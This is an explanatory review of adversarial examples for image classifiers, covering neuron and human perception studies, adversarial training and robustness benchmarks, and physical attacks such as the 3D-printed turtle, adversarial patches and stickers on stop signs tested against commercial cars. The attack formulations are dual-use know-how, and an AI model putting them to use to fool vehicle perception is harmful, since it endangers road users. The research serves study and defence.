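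A perturbation can shift the responses of people and networks in the same direction even if the two draw the line between "cat" and "dog" in different places. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* argues that two systems that correspond only in part can still respond to the same change, whether the effect is on behaviour or on neurons. Images made with adversarially trained networks affect people more strongly, but the same objection applies to them.

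### How sensitive neurons in the visual cortex are

People's answers come at the end of a long chain of processing, so they may hide large effects earlier in the brain. Guo and colleagues looked for these in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. They recorded from 21 sites, each of which picks up the activity of several neurons. For each site they measured

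sensitivity = average over images of [largest |r(x) − r(x + δ)|] / σ,

where r is the response, δ is any change within an L2 budget and σ is the normal variation in the site's response from one photograph to another. A sensitivity of 1 means that the alteration typically shifts the response by one standard deviation of this normal variation.

To find the most effective changes, the researchers ran a loop over six days:

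1. Fit an adversarially trained network to predict how each site responds to pictures.
2. Use projected gradient descent on this model to find changes that should raise or lower one site's response as much as possible.
3. Show the monkey the original and altered pictures and record the real responses.
4. Add the recordings to the data, refit the model and start again.

The sites were about ten times less sensitive than individual units near the end of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units in two adversarially trained networks. The neurons' true sensitivity may be higher than measured, because the researchers attacked them through an imperfect model, whereas they could compute exact gradients for the networks. At the smallest budget, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

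That smallest budget was an L2 distance of 1, less than the 1.73 needed to turn a single pixel from black to white. Spread evenly over the picture, it changes each color value by about two thirds of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. When online participants judged whether two pictures were identical, they were right 51% of the time at this budget, compared with 50% for guessing.

Larger changes overturned a site's apparent preference for one kind of object. One site responded weakly to unaltered pictures of dogs, but at a budget of 2.5, altered dog pictures drove it as strongly as its preferred category did. The paper's main text gives 2.5 as roughly the average for all sites, but a figure caption gives 4.0 as the average and 2.5 only for this example. At a budget of 10, altered pictures produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the sites' preferred categories. These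 pictures usually did not look like the preferred category.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reports that guiding a network's training with brain data makes the network more robust. This is compatible with the result from Guo's team, because neurons that are ten times less sensitive than an ordinary network's units could be useful models for that network, even if adversarial training does slightly better.

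### Steering one site and leaving its neighbours alone

In a follow-up with three monkeys, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to control chosen neural sites without disturbing the others (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*). In one experiment, they used 50 photographs to target three of seven sites, one at a time. The average response rose by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations at the three sites when each was targeted, while the other sites changed little. Natural photographs normally move a site's response over a range of about four standard deviations. The researchers found the changes to the pictures nearly invisible.

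When the team tried to produce chosen patterns of activity across about ten sites, the intended shift was about 2.6 times as large as the side effects. The measured effects were weaker than the model predicted. The model also predicted that no single fixed perturbation would work on every photograph, although such universal perturbations exist for networks. The monkeys' neurons may be harder to attack in this way, but the team tested this only on the model.

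Such models need checking against real neurons because they can be fragile themselves. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) examined network-based models of three human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The models predicted brain scans about equally well, but image changes too small for people to notice could push the predictions of ordinary models far outside the expected range. Models based on adversarially trained networks were much steadier. Accurate predictions for normal photographs therefore do not show that a network shares the brain's sensitivities. Nobody yet knows how the brain areas themselves would respond to these changes.

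### From neurons to what people report

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), Yuan, Xiao and colleagues tested neurons and behaviour with the same pictures. They recorded from face-selective neurons in two monkeys and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the neurons' activity, whether the monkey was looking at a human or a monkey face. The classifier was right about 98% of the time on normal photographs. They then used several methods to alter human faces to look like monkey faces. The table gives results for the largest alterations.

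| How the researchers altered human faces | Neurons' activity classified as "monkey face" | People answering "monkey face" |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by a model of the neurons' overall response pattern | 19% | 64% |
| Blended towards a monkey face drawn by an image generator | 21% | much lower than 64% |
| Made to fool 14 networks | almost no effect | almost no effect |

People saw each picture for at least a second, so the first method fooled them without a strict time limit. But the changes were plainly visible, typically about 28 steps out of 255 per pixel. The two other tests turned monkey faces or random noise into human faces. In those tests, blending in a real face fooled people most often, with success rates of 77% and 94%.

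A difference in what the teams measured could explain why the network-made images failed in Yuan's study, even though the changes were larger than any in Veerabadran's Experiments 2 to 4. Yuan's team counted how often a single picture changed category, while Veerabadran's team looked for a slight preference between two copies. A change could easily produce that preference without changing a picture's category.

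Yuan and colleagues estimate that changes had to be more than 100 times as large to fool people as to fool networks. They measured size by the mean squared change, which exaggerates the gap. For human faces altered to look like monkeys, the thresholds were 750 for people and 2.1 for networks. By straight-line distance, the measure Guo's team used, the ratio is √(750/2.1), or about 19. For monkey faces altered to look human, it is about 11. Even these ratios are probably too high, as Yuan's team acknowledges, because they could search for effective changes far more thoroughly with networks than with people.

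Brain scans of people give weaker evidence. In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks* (2019), Han, Yoon and colleagues scanned 14 people as they looked at normal photographs, photographs altered by two white-box attacks, and photographs with random noise. People sorted living things from objects with 96.6% to 99.2% accuracy, with no significant difference between the four kinds of picture. Activity in the visual cortex did differ. For the attacked photographs, it resembled the network's response pattern to the normal ones, but for random noise the match was not significant.

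The match was not significant for normal photographs either, which is odd if the measure reflects shared processing. The signals were noisy, and each kind of picture had its own scanning runs, so differences between runs may have contributed. The sorting task was also too easy to reveal a small bias. Both attacks aimed for the label "gibbon", and half the photographs showed human or animal faces, so even a person who saw a gibbon in one of these would have given the correct answer.

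### How vision could stay stable when single neurons do not

Human vision may be less stable than it seems. Guo and colleagues studied neurons with a repeated cycle of testing and refitting, and they point out that nobody had used this method to search for images that fool people. Yuan's team came closest, but they fitted their model to the neurons only once and did not update it with people's answers.

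Another is that the brain combines many neurons, so disturbing a few has little effect. Inferior temporal cortex has about 10 million neurons. If a decision depended on the average of just 1,000 independent sites, shifting one of them by five standard deviations would move the average by only 0.005 standard deviations. The same reasoning applies to networks, so the similar sensitivity of neurons and adversarially trained units does not mean monkeys and those networks are equally easy to fool.

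Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many patterns of neural activity may produce the same experience, which they call degeneracy. An attack could then greatly change the activity without changing what the animal sees. The team did not ask the monkeys to report anything about the pictures, so it cannot tell degeneracy from a change in perception that the experiment missed.

Han's team proposed that later areas of the brain correct the disturbance, and Elsayed's team proposed that feedback between areas does. Both processes take time, and Guo's team counted spikes only between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared, which may be too early to capture much correction. The bias also faded when people answered slowly after seeing flashed pictures, which fits a delayed correction. But when Yuan and colleagues followed neurons' responses over time, they found no consistent sign that network-made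 images had more effect early on. The bias also remained in Veerabadran's paired tests, where people could look for as long as they wanted.

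## Does training against attacks make a network see more as people do?

Adversarial training, which means training a network on perturbed images with their correct labels, is the main defence against faint changes. It may also affect how closely networks resemble brains, since the monkey neurons that Guo and colleagues tested were about as sensitive to altered pictures as units in adversarially trained networks. If it also makes networks classify images more as people do, much of the gap between the two comes from how developers train networks. Otherwise, a network can resist attacks while still recognising objects differently from people.

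### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on normal images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss even after an attacker has made the most harmful change δ within the budget:

minimise over θ: average of [maximum over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)].

The training program alternates between the two halves of the problem:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
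2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each image, typically with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD).
3. Hold the altered images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss for the correct labels.
4. Move on to the next batch. The weights have changed, so perturbations from earlier rounds may no longer do much harm, and the program has to make new ones each time.

The attack in step 2 makes training slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

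Many developers use a variant called TRADES, which minimizes the ordinary loss on the normal image plus a constant, β, times a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs before and after the attack. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), trained a transformer on CIFAR-10 with values of β from 2 to 6. As β rose, accuracy on normal photographs fell from 95.2% to 93.1% while robust accuracy stayed close to 71%, so a heavier penalty does not always make a network more robust.

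### Accuracy lost on normal images

A network that stops using fragile but useful patterns becomes harder to fool and less accurate on normal images. In the earlier example with two features, dropping the fragile one lowers accuracy on normal images from nearly 100% to 84%. An attacker who shifts the remaining feature by 0.1 then lowers accuracy only to about 82%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 networks from the RobustBench ranking. The last column below compares their accuracy on normal images with that of ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

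| Dataset and budget | Networks | Accuracy on normal images | Robust accuracy | Accuracy given up (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels), L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

All the ImageNet comparisons use the same design, but more than half of those for the other datasets use only a similar one. The averages also include many old networks. RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network, with 94.8% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs and 0% under attack. A 2023 network of the same design scores 92.4% and 67.3%, so its accuracy on normal photographs is only 2.4 points lower. But its developers trained it with 20 million extra synthetic images, which the ordinary network was not trained on.

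Extra training images make a network much more accurate, both on normal images and under attack. When Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on CIFAR-10's own photographs, it correctly labelled 77.2% of normal test images and 56.9% after a 40-step PGD attack. When nine in ten training images came from a diffusion model, the figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%.

### The most robust networks so far

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen by about 30 percentage points since 2017. The table lists results under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255, or the lower score where a stronger attack has since reduced it.

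| Network | Accuracy on normal images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best 2020 entry on RobustBench | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best 2023 entry on RobustBench | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The network from Bartoldson and colleagues still held first place on RobustBench in 2026. Wu's transformer has a higher score but does not appear in the ranking. The MeanSparse network briefly looked better than both, with 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench now lists it at 73.1% because an attack adapted to its design fooled it more often.

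*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a Swin-L transformer by Xu and colleagues as first on RobustBench for ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports a robust accuracy of 61.4% for this network and 62.3% for another Swin-L, in tests on 1,000 photographs. The margin of error is about three points, so the tests do not show which is better. A network with a billion parameters, trained on about a billion images, reached 71.0% in 2024.

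### Attacked images that people also get wrong

At 8/255, even the best CIFAR-10 networks mislabel about a quarter of attacked photographs. Bartoldson's team asked whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

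where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants that the team estimated from the data, and β here has nothing to do with TRADES. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Even with perfect synthetic images, the formula puts the ceiling at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take some 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The forecast extrapolates a very long way from one family of networks, so a better design or training method could change it.

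To find out why a ceiling might exist, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had misclassified. The three people were right on about 64% of them on average. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 test images, and got them all right, their overall accuracy would have been 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like a different object, and most raters made the same mistake as the network. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can therefore sometimes mislead people, at least in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

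The study was small, and the raters were not independent of the research. People did a quarter worse on the attacked images than on the originals, which means they had also misjudged some of the originals. Invalid images account for only part of the network's errors. Without them, its robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, while the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. People could usually still recognise the object in the other 1,902 images that fooled the network.

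### Guarantees, and changes to a single pixel

Measured robust accuracy depends on which attacks researchers have tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a given limit can alter the label. RobustBench includes a small network from 2020 with a proven robust accuracy of 32.2% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.6%, so the proven figure is close to the true one. But the network labels only 44.7% of unaltered photographs correctly.

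Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for larger networks. The program makes thousands of copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies, no change with an L2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 99% gives 1.16. The program can only estimate p from its sample, so the guarantee holds with a very high probability instead of complete certainty.

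This kind of guarantee can cover one-pixel attacks, because changing one pixel from black to white has an L2 length of 1.73. But with noise of σ = 0.5, the network would have to give the same label to 99.97% of the noisy copies. Stronger noise lowers the required share but also makes the object harder to recognise.

Ordinary adversarial training does not guarantee resistance to one-pixel attacks. Training at 8/255 prepares a network for changes of up to 8 steps per colour value, while successful one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 changed the values by an average of 123 to 145 steps. Training against changes with an L2 length of up to 0.5 comes closer, but one-pixel changes of that average size have an L2 length of about 0.84 to 0.98.

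The training might still help indirectly. Suppose a linear classifier has a lead just large enough to survive a change of 8/255 to every value. If its weights are spread evenly over the 1,024 pixels, the largest possible change to one pixel removes only about 3% of that lead. If all the weight is on one pixel, the same change could shift the score by about 32 times the lead. A network that is robust to faint changes could be closer to either case, so only a one-pixel attack on the trained network can show which.

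*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its simplified model of image data, every classifier has an error rate of at least 25% if an attacker can move an input further than the strength of the signal that separates the labels. In the worst case, changing one input value is enough. Real pixel values have a limited range, so this result does not predict how often one-pixel attacks would succeed.

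### Images that change what people report seeing

The strongest evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to people comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They altered photographs using four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose from nine kinds of animal, such as dog, frog or crab. Unlike in Elsayed's experiment, no distracting pattern followed the picture.

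The alterations had L2 lengths of up to 30. Alterations made with the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, even at that size. When the alterations came from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Results were similar when the pictures were shown for between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect did not depend on a brief glimpse.

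These changes were large. Spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 values, a length of 30 means about 20 steps out of 255 for each value. Guo's team pointed out that above a length of 20, an attacker could simply paste in the target object. Gaziv and colleagues tried blending each picture with a photograph of the target animal, within the same size limit, and found no effect. The robust network's changes were therefore much more effective for their size than blending, and many added features that people could recognise. The method also worked on pictures from outside the training data. When it started from random noise, people chose the intended animal 70% of the time.

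More adversarial training did not always make the changes more persuasive. Changes from the network trained at a budget of 3 affected people more than those from the networks trained at 1 or 10. The changes usually had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as they misled a second robust network.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues also relied on adversarially trained networks in their 2025 experiments on monkeys, in which altered pictures steered activity at chosen sites in the visual cortex. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a 2026 study by Prince and colleagues found that such networks gave stronger control over neurons than ordinary ones did.

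Researchers can also test the resemblance by showing people model metamers. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activity in some layer of a network as a natural photograph does. To make one, researchers usually start from noise and alter it until the activity matches. If the network keeps the same information about an object as a person does, the person should recognise the object in the metamer too.

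Feather and colleagues ran this test in 2023. According to the summary by Qian, Geisler and Wei in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), people recognised metamers from robust networks more easily, but robustness alone did not predict how recognisable the images were. People also tended to recognise a network's metamers when other networks did. This suggests that much of what makes a metamer unrecognisable is peculiar to the network that produced it. Adversarial training seems to remove some, but not all, of these peculiarities.

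### Comparing decisions with monkey cortex

Two systems can both tell cars from boats but disagree about which cars look most like boats. Qian and colleagues measured this kind of agreement between networks and two monkeys, using existing recordings of 100 neurons per monkey from two areas of the visual cortex. The monkeys had looked at 3,200 images of eight kinds of object placed on natural backgrounds.

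For each pair of categories, the researchers found the direction in the neurons' activity that best separated the two. An image's position along this direction is its decision variable, which shows how strongly the activity favours one category over the other. The researchers did the same for the last layer before each network's scores, then correlated the positions of the same images in two systems. A correlation of 1 would mean that both systems order the images the same way.

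Noise in the recordings would lower these correlations, so the researchers divided each one by the correlation between two halves of the same system. If the raw correlation between two monkeys were 0.4 and the two halves of each monkey's neurons correlated at 0.7, the corrected value would be 0.57.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| Ordinary networks with monkeys | 0.29 |
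| Adversarially trained networks with monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the nine robust networks very similar to one another, but no closer to the monkeys. Among 43 ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy matched the monkeys less well. Robust networks are usually less accurate, so from this trend alone we would expect them to match the monkeys better.

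This does not contradict the finding that robust networks and monkey neurons are similarly sensitive. Guo's team measured how much a small change to a picture changes a response, while Qian's team compared how two systems order different pictures. The exact correlations are uncertain because the data come from only two monkeys and 200 neurons. The monkeys also only looked at the pictures, so the "decisions" are the researchers' interpretation of neural activity, not choices the animals made.

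### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, by Reznik, Lapid and two colleagues, tests people's choices directly. The researchers made controversial stimuli, which are images designed to get different labels from two networks. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L), and made each image as follows:

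1. Choose two networks and give each its own target label, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Have an image generator draw a picture from a list of 130 numbers.
3. Score the picture by −log P₁(lion) − log P₂(race car), which is low only if both networks are confident in their own target.
4. Use an evolutionary search to adjust the 130 numbers and lower the score, for up to 500 generations.

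The generator had learned from ImageNet photographs, so its images contained forms that looked like objects instead of static. There were 1,008 images, three for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered label pairs. Sixty people took part, and each image went to ten of them, who chose between its two target labels.

The four networks matched people's answers on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials. The majority choice of the other nine people who saw an image matched a person's answer on 85.0% to 86.8%. The design fixes the networks' average at 50%, however closely they resemble people overall, because each answer that counts for one network counts against another. If eight of ten people call an image a lion and two call it a race car, the network that calls it a lion scores 80% and the network that calls it a race car scores 20%. The networks' scores therefore don't show that robust networks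 predict human judgements no better than a coin toss.

The design could still have revealed a difference between the four networks. When Reznik and colleagues simulated human answers using one network's own preferences, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. No network came close to this in the real experiment, so none of the four stood out as a good model of human judgement.

The researchers also tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench that weren't used to make the images. These networks give a fairer comparison because the experiment's design doesn't determine their scores. Chance performance is 50% in every row.

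| Comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Uninvolved robust network and a person | 67.3% |
| Two uninvolved robust networks | 67.2% |
| Two people | 81.3% |

The networks agreed with people much more often than chance would predict, but 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. Agreement ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% across networks, and even the best network agreed with people less often than two people agreed on average. More robust networks did not agree with people significantly more often, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

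The images may also exaggerate the gap somewhat. The researchers searched for pictures that split robust networks, but nobody searched for pictures that split people. The 17 networks were also trained similarly to the four that guided the search, so they could share some of the same errors.

The main experiment shows that a gap remains after adversarial training, but it included no ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether the training narrowed the gap. An earlier study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) compared the two kinds of network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Reznik and colleagues report that when a robust network and an ordinary one classified an image differently, people tended to agree with the robust one. When two robust networks classified an image differently, it was often unrecognisable to people.

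Adversarial training might have these mixed effects because it only trains a network to label images within a small distance of the training photographs. The network can learn to ignore a faint pattern on a picture of a lion, but it isn't directly trained to separate lions from other objects in images further away. The 1,008 generated images had no such distance limit. Salvatore and colleagues also found that robust networks assign each label to a narrower range of images than ordinary networks do, but that range is still far wider than the one photographs cover.

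Generative classifiers, which also learn what images of each category look like, might provide some of the missing guidance. In the 2020 study, they predicted people's choices on MNIST and CIFAR-10 better than purely discriminative networks did. It is not yet known whether they would also do so on images like the 1,008 made from ImageNet categories.

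## Attacks on real objects seen through a camera

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers changed the numbers in an image file and gave them straight to the network. An attacker outside the system usually can't do that, and can only change an object, such as a road sign, that the system's camera will photograph. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers showed that attacks designed for this situation can still fool a network. Published attacks have worked much less often on cars that people can buy.

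### What a camera does to a perturbation

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin and colleagues printed normal and altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and cropped each picture from the result. Some of the altered pictures still fooled the network. The conditions were easy, though, with normal indoor lighting and the phone pointed almost straight at the page.

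Printing alone can defeat an attack, because printers reproduce colours inexactly. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test with six pictures and budgets of 2 to 16 steps out of 255. Printing destroyed the changes made by the ordinary fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, and the network labelled the photographed printouts correctly. The attacks worked again when the researchers computed the loss from each printed and photographed picture instead of from the file. In many cases the network then mislabelled every printout, although the same changes worked poorly when the network received the file directly.

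Distance removes fine detail, much as resizing can average away a single altered pixel. Suppose a car's camera covers a 60-degree view with 1,920 pixels. A stop sign 76 centimetres wide is about 100 pixels wide in the image at 12 metres, but only 17 at 76 metres. At 76 metres, each pixel blends a patch of the sign more than 4 centimetres across, so any finer pattern disappears. Turning the sign squeezes the pattern sideways, and sun or shade changes its brightness. The camera also adds noise and adjusts the exposure and colours.

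Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, point out two more limits. An attack on an image file can alter the whole picture, but someone who tampers with a road sign can't change the background. The changes to the sign must also be strong enough for the camera to register.

### Averaging over many simulated views

The usual remedy is to simulate all these disturbances while searching for the perturbation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this expectation over transformation (EOT). Their attack looks for the altered image or surface pattern x′ that maximises

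average over t of [log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x))].

Here x is the original and t is a random transformation, such as a rotation followed by a change of lighting. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty for a visible change. The distance is measured on a colour scale designed so that equal distances look about equally large to people. At each step the program draws a new set of transformations, averages their gradients and adjusts x′.

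Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, rather than the probabilities themselves, favours changes that work from every angle. For example, a pattern that gets 99.9% for "rifle" from the front and 30% from the side has a higher average probability (65%) than one that gets 60% from both. But the first pattern's average logarithm is lower, at −0.60 compared with −0.51, so the search selects the second.

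EOT also works for solid objects. For a fixed position and lighting, each pixel in the rendered picture is a weighted sum of points in the object's surface pattern, plus a constant. This makes it easy to compute the gradient with respect to the surface pattern.

In a simulation with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each tested under 1,000 random transformations, Inception-v3 gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time. Athalye and colleagues then tested ten digital 3D models with 20 target labels each. The average success rate was 83.4%, but it was much lower for some objects. Covering a wider range of views generally takes a larger, more visible change, and the attack isn't guaranteed to work from views outside the simulated range.

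### The turtle that a network labelled a rifle

For the physical test, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surface patterns. Colour 3D printing was quite inaccurate, so they added random colour errors to the simulation, along with camera noise and lighting from half to twice normal brightness. They then walked around the objects and took 100 photographs of each.

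| Object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target "rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target "espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects every time. When it did not give an altered print the target label, it often chose a related one, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle, so the pattern seems to have pushed it towards a group of related labels.

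A person would still see a turtle. Some of the alterations in the study were imperceptible and others noticeable, but the researchers tested neither kind on people. They had full access to the network's weights, and the network had to classify a picture dominated by one object.

### A printed patch that works in any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on hiding the change. They replaced part of the picture with a brightly patterned sticker, and used EOT to make the sticker work anywhere. The search chooses the patch p that maximises

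average over x, t and l of log P(target | A(p, x, t, l)),

where A pastes the patch into photograph x at location l after rotating or resizing it by t. Because the average covers many photographs, the attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the scene. The result can go online for anyone to print.

In the best-known demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a sticker of their adversarial patch next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had designed the patch using five ImageNet networks, including VGG16, so this was a white-box attack. To test patches more systematically, they digitally pasted them in different sizes at random positions in 400 photographs. The patches produced the label "toaster" far more often than a picture of a real toaster of the same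 size, so their effect did not come only from looking like a toaster.

Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch exploits the way classifiers are trained. A photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network learns to find the most prominent item, and the patch is more prominent than any real object. If so, the attack is partly a result of the task, and a detector, which locates and labels each object separately, might report both a banana and a toaster.

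People would notice the patch but might take it for art. A version disguised as a tie-dye peace sign was still much of the way as effective. The patch was less effective against a phone app that the team had not designed it for, and worked there only if it filled a large part of the picture. Adversarial training against faint changes does not guarantee protection against patches or one-pixel attacks.

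### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues wanted to alter a real road sign without making drivers suspicious. They limited the changes to a few areas of the sign, so that the stickers would look like graffiti. Their method minimises

λ · ‖M · δ‖ + N + average over photographs xᵢ of loss(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), target).

M is a mask that allows changes only where the stickers go, and Tᵢ moves and turns the stickers to match the sign in each photograph. N penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The average covers real photographs taken from different distances and angles as well as simulated changes, because simulation alone may miss some physical effects. The researchers chose where to put the stickers by first running the search over the whole sign and looking at where the changes were concentrated.

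The team built and attacked two classifiers, one for 17 common US signs and one for German signs, with US stop signs substituted for the German ones. They photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres. They then filmed some of the signs from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and tested every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images to which the classifier assigned the chosen wrong label, a speed limit of 45 or 80.

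| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Photographs | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster with faint changes over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers spelling "LOVE" and "HATE" | US signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

A person would notice the stickers but could still read the sign. The classifier's confidence in its wrong answers was lower than the success rates suggest. From 1.5 metres away at an angle of 45 degrees, it gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%.

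The researchers cropped every picture by hand, so the classifier never had to find the sign. When they cropped the images more randomly, the black and white stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. A car needs a detector to find signs in a whole street scene. Eykholt's group later adapted the attack to detectors, and other researchers tried that version, among other attacks, on commercial cars.

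### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed limit signs. One successful attack is little evidence of how cars in general would respond. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2025.

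Wang and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to keep the system from detecting a sign. Earlier work had shown that the attacks transfer between research detectors, and one had reportedly fooled a commercial car. They designed each attack on two research detectors, without access to the cars' software, then drove each car past the altered signs three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

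| Car and sign | Attacks that worked | Car remembers signs |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 0 of 6 | no |
| Car 2, stop | 2 of 6 | yes |
| Car 2, 25 mph | 0 of 6 | yes |
| Car 3, 25 mph | 0 of 6 | yes |
| Car 4, 25 mph | 0 of 6 | yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked (6.7%), compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. But both worked in all three runs. One was the attack from Eykholt's group, which had transferred between research detectors only 18.9% of the time, so a commercial product can be easier to fool than a research system.

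Wang and colleagues ran the tests on the roof of a parking garage, in sunshine and at 5 miles per hour. They ran each combination only three times, so an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63%. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

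In a more alarming press release, UC Irvine (2025) said that stickers on stop or speed limit signs can confuse self-driving vehicles and cause possibly hazardous driving. In the experiment, no attack hid a speed limit sign, a person drove the cars, and the measured effect was a symbol missing from a display.

### Why a car that remembers signs is harder to fool

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its location. The researchers put a sign in view of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. The three cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

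To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach, because one correct detection is enough. If the approach has m moments at which the car could store the sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability f, then

chance of hiding a sign = f^m
chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f)^m.

A system that remembers the signs it has detected is less vulnerable to attacks that hide signs but more vulnerable to attacks that create false ones. If an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of five independent moments, it hides a sign 3% of the time, because it must succeed at all five, but makes a false one appear 97% of the time, because one success is enough.

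Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to measurements on research detectors, using full access to the weights. The attack from Eykholt's group hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average. It nearly always worked from more than 20 metres away, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, so a system with memory would usually have registered the sign. Wang's group estimated the overall success rate at 6.6%. The formula treats successive moments as independent, but an attack that works at one moment may be more likely to work at the next, which would make hiding a sign easier than the formula predicts.

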